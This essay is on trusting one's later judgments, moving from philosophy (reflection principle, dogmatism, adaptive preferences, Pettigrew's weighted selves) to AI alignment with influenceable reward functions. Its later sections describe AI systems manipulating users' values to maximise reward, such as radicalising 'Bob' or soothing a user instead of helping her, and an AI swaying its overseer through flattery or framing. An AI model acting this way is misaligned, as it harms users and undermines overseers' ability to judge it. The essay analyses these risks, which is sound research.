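A man who is sure he could never accept life in a wheelchair may learn that many people who say this later change their minds. Even if he expects to change his mind too, adopting the later opinion now makes sense only if his later self will understand something he doesn't. If he will merely have stopped thinking about what he lost, his present opinion may be the better one.

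### Treating a later self as an expert

Philosophers have worked this idea out most precisely for beliefs about facts. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a rule he had proposed in 1984, the *reflection principle*. It concerns *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A person's present credence in a statement A, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be r, should also be r:

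P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Here P₀ stands for her credences now and P₁ for her credences later. Usually she does not know what she will think later, so her present credence should be an average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by how likely each is. If she thinks that tomorrow she is equally likely to be 80% or 40% confident of rain, she should be 60% confident today.

Van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening and updates the figure overnight. A critic reads the forecaster's manual and finds that any possible overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning. The critic can tell that the method is flawed without waiting to see whether it rains. The morning forecast draws on everything the evening one did and more, so no one should be able to know in the evening that the morning figure will be higher or lower.

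In 1984 van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument, which he later explained with a story about a boy called Pierino. Pierino would swap one toy block for three marbles today, but he knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. Someone can buy three of his marbles for one block now and sell them back next year for nine blocks. Pierino thinks each trade is fair, yet he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer thought such stories were a good basis for the principle. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible because it has so many convincing counterexamples.

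### Drugs, forgetting and a persuasive magician

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to the reflection principle, which tells people to adopt now the credence they expect to have later. David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If a woman knows she will take it tomorrow, the principle tells her to be 99% sure today. William Talbott describes a man eating spaghetti who expects to forget what he had for dinner. Later he will remember only that he eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so his credence that he had it that night will be 0.1. It would be foolish for him to doubt now that he is eating spaghetti. Van Fraassen replies to a similar case that the later self should have no definite opinion about that particular meal, but the man could still make a sensible bet on it.

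A later self can also know less, and so judge worse, even if nothing has gone wrong with her mind. In a story by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she can see where she is along the way. But once she arrives, she has to give her memories of the mountains only a 50% chance of being accurate, even though the monks never altered them, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea.

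In most real cases the later self is only partly unreliable. Briggs discusses Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician who will announce how a fair coin has landed. A woman is 90% sure that Persi knows the result, but he is so eloquent that she will become certain of whatever he says. If he is guessing, he has an even chance of being right. So if she supposes that he will convince her the coin landed heads, she should now be 95% confident of heads, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus the 5% chance that he guesses correctly.

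Briggs concludes that people should follow the reflection principle exactly only if they are certain that they will learn nothing false and will respond to the evidence as they now think they should. Everyone else should apply a correction:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how much the person expects her later credence to exceed what her evidence will then support. For Persi, r is 1 and D is 0.05. For LSQ, if nothing she might learn could make flying likely, D cancels the whole increase and she keeps her current credence. The formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability. It is useful because people who apply it have to estimate how far, and in which direction, their later judgment will go wrong.

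The direction of the expected errors matters because ordinary fallibility is no reason to distrust a later self. Briggs describes a character, invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. The character expects these errors to cancel out, so his D is zero and he can follow the original principle.

Someone who expects to take LSQ, a drug that will make her believe she can fly, could still lose money to a clever bookmaker, just as Pierino loses his blocks. Briggs thinks this shows only that she doubts her future self, not that her present beliefs contradict each other. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for telling self-doubt from incoherence is too strict and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent. Either way, she can protect her money by giving her wallet to a friend before she takes the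 drug, without starting to believe now that she can fly.

D is much harder to estimate when a person's standards of judgment will change. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may attend a university where all the professors think people can choose what to believe. He expects that he would come to believe in God there. If he thinks the university would ruin his judgment, he should ignore the prediction. But if he thinks it would teach him to notice evidence he has been missing, he should become more confident that God exists before he enrolls. He might also expect some of both. He can't use the formula to decide which view to take, because he has to estimate D using the same standards that the university would change.

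### Why van Fraassen thinks Ulysses is no exception

Ulysses seems to be another counterexample. Before he hears the Sirens, he believes that steering towards them would be disastrous. He expects that once he hears them, he will believe that steering towards them would bring peace and happiness. He is surely right not to believe this already.

Van Fraassen gives two answers, depending on what the song does. If it takes away Ulysses' control over his own mind, his words at the mast do not express a real opinion, any more than when someone talks in his sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates. The reflection principle then does not apply to him, just as it does not apply to a man who expects to be dead. But if Ulysses will still be in control, he should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict the change as he would predict the weather.

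Van Fraassen illustrates this commitment with a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. She is not a materialist, but she learns that her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should reply that, having been warned, she will take care not to mistake a growing sympathy with materialism for a considered opinion. He compares her to people who can predict rain from the pain of their chilblains. When their chilblains get worse, they learn to wait for a sharper pain before making the prediction.

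The comparison is less reassuring than van Fraassen suggests. People with chilblains can check their predictions against the rain, but the scientist has no similar check on her feelings about materialism. She may try to correct for the effect of her diet but correct too little, or so much that she ignores a good argument. People who judge what is valuable or acceptable usually lack such a check too.

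Van Fraassen's other answer is also easy to abuse. The Russian nobleman told his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he lost his ideals, in effect declaring in advance that his later opinions would not be his own, though nothing impaired his judgment in middle age. Van Fraassen admits that some cases are unclear, such as a man who feels confident that he can drive home after an aperitif and a bottle or two of wine. To classify such cases fairly, a person needs some sign of impairment other than the later self's disagreement.

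### Resolving to ignore the evidence

Bridget, the woman who locked away her theology books, could defend herself with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in 1972 and published in 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out its steps. Suppose Bridget knows that her religion is true. Then any evidence against it is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion. She can work this out, so she knows it too. If she accepts such evidence, she will lose a true belief or gain a false one, which is what she most wants to avoid. She should therefore resolve now to ignore any evidence against her religion.

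The conclusion seems absurd, because people who know something do not normally think they may ignore all evidence against it. The usual reply is that knowledge can be lost. When Bridget encounters strong evidence against her religion, she may no longer know that it is true, so she may no longer be entitled to dismiss the evidence. Kripke answered that his argument was about a resolution she makes in advance, while she still has the knowledge.

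Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to argue against resolving to ignore future evidence. A billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that causes a day of illness. The money is paid for the intention alone, so the person will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do something one knows it will be irrational to do. On this view, if it will be irrational to ignore the evidence when it arrives, it is irrational to resolve now to ignore it.

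This works against a mere resolution to ignore evidence, but Bridget gave the key to a friend, so she will never see the evidence and need not intend to ignore it. One can still criticise that arrangement on the grounds that she might be wrong. If she is 95% sure of her religion, there is a 5% chance that the books would correct a serious mistake. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) thinks that the best existing replies to Kripke also base decisions on probabilities instead of on what people know, but he considers them an overreaction. Basing decisions on probabilities is still good advice for Bridget, because being certain feels much the same whether or not one actually knows.

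Avoiding evidence can still be sensible. Kripke himself later wrote that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one". Someone who has twice lost money to a charming salesman may refuse to hear about his next investment. Even if she isn't certain that it is bad, she has good reason to think she would judge it badly after an hour with him. In Briggs's terms, she expects D to be large. Bridget has no comparable evidence that reading theology impairs her judgment.

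### "I'll be glad I did it"

Whether a belief about rain is right doesn't depend on who holds it or when, so a later self who has more evidence and reasons equally well is probably closer to the truth. It is less obvious that a later preference has the same advantage. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a principle for preferences modelled on the one for beliefs. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she will be no worse at judging by then.

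People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later be glad they did. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. The same reasoning goes wrong for a 14-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby. She can predict that she will love her child and will not wish she had waited, but it does not follow that she should have a baby now, when waiting would give her a better education and make her a better mother.

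Harman denies that love will cloud the girl's later judgment. As a mother, she may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably be glad that this particular child exists. Her preference is reasonable because she loves him, so it would be unreasonable at 14, when she has no such child to love. The later self has made no mistake, but she has not discovered any reason that the earlier self overlooked.

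Harman's more controversial example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. If they refuse, he will probably grow up happy, with friends and interests shaped by his deafness, and they will love the person he has become. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant. She assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which many deaf people reject. But someone who disagrees with her about deafness can still accept that the parents' future gladness doesn't show they should refuse, since they would be about as glad whether or not the implant was the better choice.

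It also matters how the person would feel if they chose differently. If the girl waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad that she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. Her gladness would therefore support whichever option she took. A stricter test would require both that she would be glad if she acted and that she would be sorry if she did not. Harman's cases do not refute this test, though she thinks they give some reason to doubt it.

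Harman thinks future gladness is a good guide when it indicates that the choice is best in the ways the person should care about. Working on the paper meets this condition, because if the person chose the film, by the next day the pleasure would be over and the work would still need doing. Jessica, who approved of her detention after recovering from mania, is closer to this case than to the young mother's. She judged her stay in hospital by its effect on things she had cared about all along, and was not glad of it because of a new attachment it had given her.

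Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is less clear. A man who dislikes authority expects the army to make him tougher and more respectful, and to make him value these traits. He will then approve of the result by standards the army gave him, so his approval is weak evidence that he chose well unless he already has some reason to want those standards. Parents' reports about parenthood, a transformative experience, raise a related problem. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally rely on such reports when deciding whether to become a mother, but discusses the objection that parents may confuse being glad that their children exist with having made a good choice.

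### Wanting what is available

A lack of alternatives can change a person's standards without anyone intending it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster named this process after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People with *adaptive preferences* have come to want less, without noticing, because they could not get more. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. He also distinguished it from learning, as when someone who has lived in both the city and the country may prefer the city because she knows what each is like.

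Elster suggested that changes in preference caused by adaptation can often be reversed, unlike those caused by learning. A woman who learned from experience that she prefers the city will still prefer it if she has to move back to the country. If she had merely adapted to the city, she will probably adapt again and come to prefer the country. An observer can therefore test whether a later judgment reflects learning by asking what would happen to it if the lost option became available again.

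A violinist who loses the use of a hand may come to care more about teaching than performing. If her hand recovered and she gave up her pupils at once, her preference for teaching was probably adaptive, and so poor evidence that teaching is the better life. It might still have been a good preference to have, because it let her enjoy the life open to her instead of spending years longing for the stage. Her doctor should take her present wishes seriously, but a young violinist choosing a career should not rely on her comparison of the two lives. Whether she would return to performing is hard to test, because most injured hands do not recover, and a woman who has taught for ten years may have obligations to her pupils that keep her teaching.

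### Reaching for values one does not yet grasp

A person who distrusted every later change in her values could never set out to acquire a new one. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard defends people who try to do this. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which mostly bores her now. She cannot fully explain why the music is worth loving, because she hopes to learn that from the class. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*. The student knows that she has only a partial grasp of the value she is acting on, so she expects her later self to understand better why the effort was worthwhile.

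Callard's account gives the later self authority that Harman's does not. The music student thinks she is missing something and treats her boredom as a defect to correct. If she loves Brahms in five years, she will have achieved what she was trying to do, and her earlier indifference will not count against that love. The 14-year-old, by contrast, does not think she is failing to appreciate something about a child who does not exist yet.

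But a recruit to a cult, like a student learning to appreciate Brahms, may feel that he dimly perceives a great truth and that his doubts are a failing. His sense of progress cannot distinguish him from the student, but other people can look at how each of them is changing. The student can skip a class, read critics who dislike Brahms and discover after a year that she still prefers jazz. She will also remember being bored and can describe what she now hears that she used to miss. If the cult punishes doubt and keeps recruits away from their old friends, his conviction would look the same whether or not the doctrine was true.

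Callard's defence also covers only changes that people work towards. It does not cover dementia, which nobody seeks, or the values that people often pick up from colleagues in a new job, usually without aiming to, even though these may be wiser than their old ones.

### How much should suspicion count?

This example uses invented numbers to show how much this kind of suspicion should reduce trust in a later judgment. A doctor has to judge whether a drug company's way of promoting its products is acceptable. At first she thinks it is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. After working with the company for a year, she will give a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If nothing has swayed her, she is right 90% of the time. But there is a probability c that the company's hospitality has swayed her, in which case she will say "acceptable" regardless of the facts. No one, including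 her, can tell whether this has happened.

Suppose c, the chance that the company has swayed her, is 0.2, and imagine 100 cases, in half of which the practice is acceptable. In the 20 cases where she has been swayed, she always says "acceptable" and is right 10 times. In the other 80, she says "acceptable" 40 times and is right 36 times. In total, 46 of her 60 "acceptable" judgments are right, or about 77%. She says "unacceptable" 40 times, only when she hasn't been swayed, and is right 36 times, or 90%. In general, if she says the practice is acceptable, the probability that it is acceptable is (0.9 + 0.1c) / (1 + c).

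| Chance that she has been swayed (c) | Probability it is acceptable after she says "acceptable" | Probability it is acceptable after she says "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

As c rises, a verdict in the direction of the influence becomes weaker evidence, but a verdict against the influence is equally strong evidence at any c below 1. If the doctor ignores the possibility that she has been swayed, she will be 90% confident after saying "acceptable". At c = 0.2, her earlier self should be only 77% confident given that verdict, so Briggs's D, the difference between the two, is about 0.13.

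The discount matters more if the doctor has given an earlier verdict. Suppose she judged the practice "unacceptable" before she met anyone from the company, with the same 90% reliability, and that her two verdicts do not share sources of error. If she now says "acceptable" and c is 0, the verdicts cancel out and the odds are even again. If c is 0.2, the probability that the practice is acceptable is only 0.27.

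Experience may have made her a better judge. But even if she now never makes a mistake when unswayed, the probability that the practice is acceptable rises only to 0.36. She would approve every acceptable practice but also one unacceptable practice in five, so her approval favours "acceptable" by at most five to one. Her earlier verdict favoured "unacceptable" by nine to one. However expert she had become, her later approval could outweigh that verdict only if c were below one in nine. The same arithmetic would apply to an overseer who had spent a year working with an AI system, if the influence ran in only one direction.

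A doctor with ties to a company may condemn it too readily because she is anxious to prove her independence, and then her judgment of "unacceptable" also loses some of its force. Asking her about a similar practice at a company she has never dealt with would help. If she condemns the practice there but approves of it at the company she knows, and cannot point to a relevant difference, her ties have probably swayed her.

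Her first verdict may also have been biased. If she began the year with a grudge against drug companies, her early judgment of "unacceptable" should be discounted similarly, and her later approval may deserve more trust than the figures above suggest.

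## Can the values a person holds at different times be combined into one aim?

A man who longed to travel at 25 and wants a quiet home at 50 may have made no mistake at either age. If so, it makes little sense to ask which judgment to trust. One could instead look for a single aim that reflects everything he values over his lifetime. Philosophers have tried this for people planning their own lives, and computer scientists have tried it for AI systems that serve people and may change what those people want.

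### The man who wanted to be a poet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether a desire that someone has lost can still give them a reason to act. He criticizes a common theory of self-interest, which holds that people's lives go better when their desires are fulfilled. The theory also holds that timing makes no difference in itself, so it is irrational to care less about a pain just because it will come next year. Together, these claims seem to imply that past desires count as much as present and future ones.

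Parfit supposes that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, although he thinks no less of poetry. If past desires count as much as present ones, he has a strong reason to write poems now, which hardly anyone believes. But a defender of this view who dismisses the desire because it is past can no longer claim that timing makes no difference.

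The example is persuasive partly because writing poetry would take the man years of work he no longer wants to do. If he only had to keep his early notebooks, many people would feel he had some reason to do so for his younger self's sake. So the case supports giving past desires little weight more clearly than it supports giving them none. The man can also look back on his ambition, understand it and decline to take it up again. The patients Franklin-Hall has in mind cannot do this, so their old values may have a stronger claim than his.

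### Pettigrew's weighted sum

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He wrote the book after a long time spent deciding whether to adopt a child. As Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for changing selves I*, his current values might push him to remain child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that someone in this position should think of himself as a collective, made up of selves who want different things. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

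V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [w₁u₁(a, s) + w₂u₂(a, s) + … + wₙuₙ(a, s)]

Here *s* is a way the world might be, and P(s) is how likely the present self thinks it is. Only the present self supplies probabilities. Each self gives the result a value *u* and has a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a man of 35 is deciding whether to adopt and, for simplicity, is certain what will happen either way. His selves at different times would rate the two lives as follows, using invented numbers.

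| Self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| At 20, when he hoped for a large family | 8 | 2 |
| At 35, now | 4 | 7 |
| At 50, after living with the choice | 9 | 7 |

The last row describes two possible versions of the man, because his values at 50 depend on whether he adopts. If the weights from youngest to oldest are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, adopting scores 5.9 and not adopting scores 6.5, so he should stay child-free. If the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, he should adopt, because adopting scores 6.9 and not adopting still scores 6.5.

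The result therefore depends on the weights, and there are several plausible ways to set them. If every year of life counted equally, a young person's long future would outweigh the present. McMahan's view that concern should weaken along with psychological ties would favour the selves closest to the present. The man could also give less weight to selves that come about in suspicious ways. Otherwise a drug that made him delighted with everything would look like an excellent choice, because his delighted self would rate the result so highly. But to do that, he must already have decided which changes in his values are acceptable.

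In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance but see two further difficulties. One is that people's plans may be inconsistent if they set the weights afresh at each decision. For example, a man of 30 who gives most weight to his present self may plan to adopt a child at 35. At 35 he may drop the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened, because he now gives most weight to his 35-year-old self.

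People's present values may also not be separate from the weights they give to other selves. If the man rates adopting at 4 partly because he knows he would be a happy father, adding the future father's 9 counts some of that happiness twice. If he rates a life low *because* he would come to enjoy it, as den Hartogh does with *Teletubbies*, adding the later enjoyment overrules him.

### An assistant that can change the person it serves

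Carroll and colleagues mainly ask what an AI system should aim at when its actions can change the values by which people judge it. They imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. Her first request is a small Ulysses contract. But if developers had trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but the assistant's method would have horrified her at the start.

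Researchers usually describe an AI system's decisions with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that gives every step a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A Markov decision process has only one reward function, which never changes.

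Carroll and colleagues add a set of *cognitive states* that the person can be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how the person rates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the number the person would give in state θ when action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′*. Actions can change the person as well as the world, so the model gives the probability of each new pair of world and cognitive state:

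T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total rating when the person rates every step as they would in θ. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer must then decide which state's ratings to use.

### Bob over three steps

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step. Bob rates the two actions differently in the two states:

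| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would not want to see this material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want to see it even if he stopped being one. No policy gets the top rating from both Bobs, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. It might seem natural to maximise *real-time reward*, in which Bob rates each step by the values he has at that step. If the system never shows the material, he rates each step 10, for a total of 30. If it always does, natural Bob rates the first step −100 and influenced Bob rates the other two 100 each, for a total of 100. Every other sequence scores lower than both, so a system with this aim turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With only two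 steps, it would leave him alone, because always showing the material would total 0 and never showing it would total 20.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial values prevents this. Natural Bob rates three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of nothing at 30. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the same rule gives 300 for showing him conspiracy theories at every step and −300 for leaving him alone. If he later recovered by chance, the system would push him back towards conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on his latest values might not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he is.

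Scoring everything by Bob's final values is worse still. The system can influence Bob and have all three steps scored by his new values, for a total of 300. Even with a single step, it would influence him, because that scores 100 instead of 10.

Pettigrew's formula does not protect Bob by itself. If the system always shows the material, Bob has one natural self and two influenced selves over the three steps. If each self rates the whole period and all three get equal weight, the average of −300, 300 and 300 is 100, which is again higher than 30. To protect Bob, someone would have to give his influenced selves less than about 55% of the total weight and justify that choice.

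If natural Bob rated the first step toward becoming a conspiracy theorist below −170 instead of −100, the system would leave him alone over three steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to reverse the result, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. Adding their ratings makes sense only if the numbers measure the same thing, and neither Bob can check whether they do.

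Another case in the paper shows the problem with adding more clearly. In one cognitive state, a person rates inaction by the system at 5 and being influenced by it at 0. In the other, they rate them at 25 and 20. They prefer inaction in both states, yet a system maximising real-time reward will influence them, because this moves them into the second state, where they rate everything higher. A person who became more cheerful without changing any of their preferences might give such ratings. Some would say that the cheerfulness is worth having. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that both selves share, which is the better answer if the person understands what they are turning down.

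### Eight aims and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system. Several resemble what developers already do. Many recommender systems that plan ahead count each click as it happens, which is close to real-time reward. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare finished answers. On one interpretation, this resembles final reward, because an answer can flatter or mislead people before they judge it.

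| Aim | Whose values score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Lets the system choose its own judge |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Locks those values in, and can leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them badly |
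| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but values must develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Present values, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system can do less |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
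| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that serves someone's initial values can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the poet to show how. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets started. An assistant serving his present ambition would encourage him. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because it counts only the younger Derek's ratings. Unlike Parfit's man, who can simply ignore his lost ambition, Derek has an assistant that still pursues it for him.

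No planning length prevents every kind of harmful influence. Clickbait pleases people immediately but makes them trust the website less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will serve it, while one that plans further ahead may not. In Bob's case, however, the system influences him only if it looks far enough ahead.

Carroll and colleagues devised *ParetoUD*, which gives every self a veto. The system may adopt a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Natural Bob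 vetoes every policy that shows him conspiracy theories.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. They prove that each aim *can* go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. A system that does too little leaves people where they would have been without it, which is usually a smaller harm than turning them into conspiracy theorists. Doing too little is a more serious fault in a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because these are meant to change people.

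### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a cleverer formula would solve the problem. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired again.

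Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the other system to leave Bob alone. If both judgments are right, any rule that uses only the structure will get at least one case wrong, because it must treat them alike. A designer could easily write a separate rule for each case, but a general assistant will meet thousands of situations that nobody has sorted beforehand.

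A natural objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. When Diana is energetic, she probably understands her own tiredness clearly, while Bob may now hold false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Their doubt seems right as a practical warning but is weaker as a claim about ethics, because a fuller description of how each person changed might still settle which self to follow.

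Their definition of a cognitive state groups beliefs and moods with values, because present methods of learning what people want cannot separate them. This blurs some of these differences. They agree that a person who turns down a second breakfast has probably not changed their values, and that it would be strange to count every change of belief as a change in what someone wants. Suppose Bob still cares about honesty and his family's safety, and wants conspiracy theories only because he now thinks they are true. The system could then score its actions by what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. His new ratings would no longer count, though Diana's still would, but somebody would have to decide which of his beliefs were mistaken.

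In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two other colleagues argue more generally that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. Two people can give the same rating for different reasons, and the rating does not show what those reasons are. On this view, a new rating is not enough to show that a person's values have changed. One also has to know what the person now cares about and why. They also propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and are agreed by the people affected, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A personal trainer may push a tired client who has signed up for training, but a news service has no such permission to change its readers, even if they would approve afterwards.

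Another approach is to look for one correct set of values behind all the changing ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues treat this as an example of privileged reward. They doubt that such values exist in a single definite form, and point out that nobody can put Bob into that ideal state and ask him. They would also like future models to let people express views about changes in their own values. Natural Bob could then say that he is willing to change his mind after reading good evidence, but not after weeks of videos that a system chose to keep him watching. This would resemble the resolution preferences Davis discusses for advance directives.

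### Simulating the cost of holding people to their past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in by simulation. In their model, each of 1,000 people has a personal AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and another list represents the values that would suit their surroundings best, which keep changing. The assistant builds its own picture of the person's values, M, from the values it observes, V:

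M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The number λ is the assistant's learning rate. If it is 0.1, the new picture gives 10% of the weight to the person's latest values, 9% to those one step earlier, 8.1% to those before that, and so on. The result is a weighted sum of selves much like Pettigrew's, except that future selves get no weight. Tomašev and colleagues make this comparison and treat it as an objection to such assistants.

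People in the model learn from their surroundings and from one another, but the assistant also pulls them towards its outdated picture. For one person on their own, in surroundings that change at a steady speed, the delay has a simple formula. If α is the strength of the assistant's pull and *w* is how fast the person learns from the surroundings, then in the long run the person is this many steps behind:

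(α + λ) / (λw)

With the default values of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for *w*, the person lags 40 steps behind. The delay would be 20 steps with no pull (α = 0) and 100 with a pull of 0.4. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm. For example, raising λ to 0.5 while keeping the pull at 0.1 would cut the delay to 24 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in the surroundings. People whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using them. In the model, people stop relying on an assistant when its picture of them no longer fits. Here the picture still fitted well because the person and the picture were both out of date.

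The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and it contains no data about real people. The assistant can only pull people towards values they held before, and people do better the closer they are to what their surroundings favour, so it follows almost immediately that a stronger pull makes them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their measure would still count such resistance as a loss. If everyone around Bob were becoming a conspiracy theorist, an assistant that held him to his old values would do him good but lower his score.

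The proposed remedy has the same limitation. It would weaken the assistant's influence whenever the person's values are far from those that suit the surroundings. This works well in the simulation because the program has access to the suitable values. A real assistant would have to guess them and assume that the person ought to adopt them.

### Asking the person at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, do not look for a single score that decides which changes are good. They want a system to improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. One limit is *reflective endorsement*. If τ is everything that happens up to time T, and θ_T is the person's set of preferences at that time, then

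D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is measured at the end because people often come to approve of things that were unpleasant at the time, such as a hard course of study, and to regret things they enjoyed.

Bob would pass this test, because after three steps of conspiracy theories he approves of everything the system did. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with *nudges*, attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Under one popular test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. But like Harman's army recruit, people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's alternative requires people to approve both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends that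 requirement to every self a person might become.

Kanwal and Tran reject ParetoUD as too cautious, since it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. This removes the earlier self's veto, so they need other limits to protect people like Bob. One restricts how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. For an educational system, the comparison might be with a human tutor. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran also want systems to avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their deeper values, and to keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants.

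The rule about factual errors would help Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it need not stop the trainer from nudging Diana. But it applies only to matters of fact. Suppose an assistant gradually makes a religious woman indifferent to her faith by filling her evenings with other things. It tells her nothing untrue, and she does not mind the change when she looks back. Only the limit on how much she changes could count against the assistant, and it would count equally against a good teacher who had changed her just as much by giving her reasons. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the limit open, and say that choosing it requires a view about which changes are acceptable.

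## How does long use of AI change people's judgments?

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far an AI system may change someone's preferences, but it is hard to set that limit without knowing how much such systems change them already. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this, and most of their studies last no more than a few weeks.

A person overseeing an AI system may come to approve of behaviour she rejected on her first day. She may have learned from good reasons, for instance by checking hundreds of cases and finding that they ended well. She may have got used to the behaviour, as people get used to road noise. The system may have swayed her by framing or flattery, perhaps by describing its work in confident language or praising her decisions. Or she may approve out of fatigue, if approving takes one click and objecting requires a written explanation. Her verdict would be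 the same under all four explanations, so researchers who record only verdicts cannot tell which change took place.

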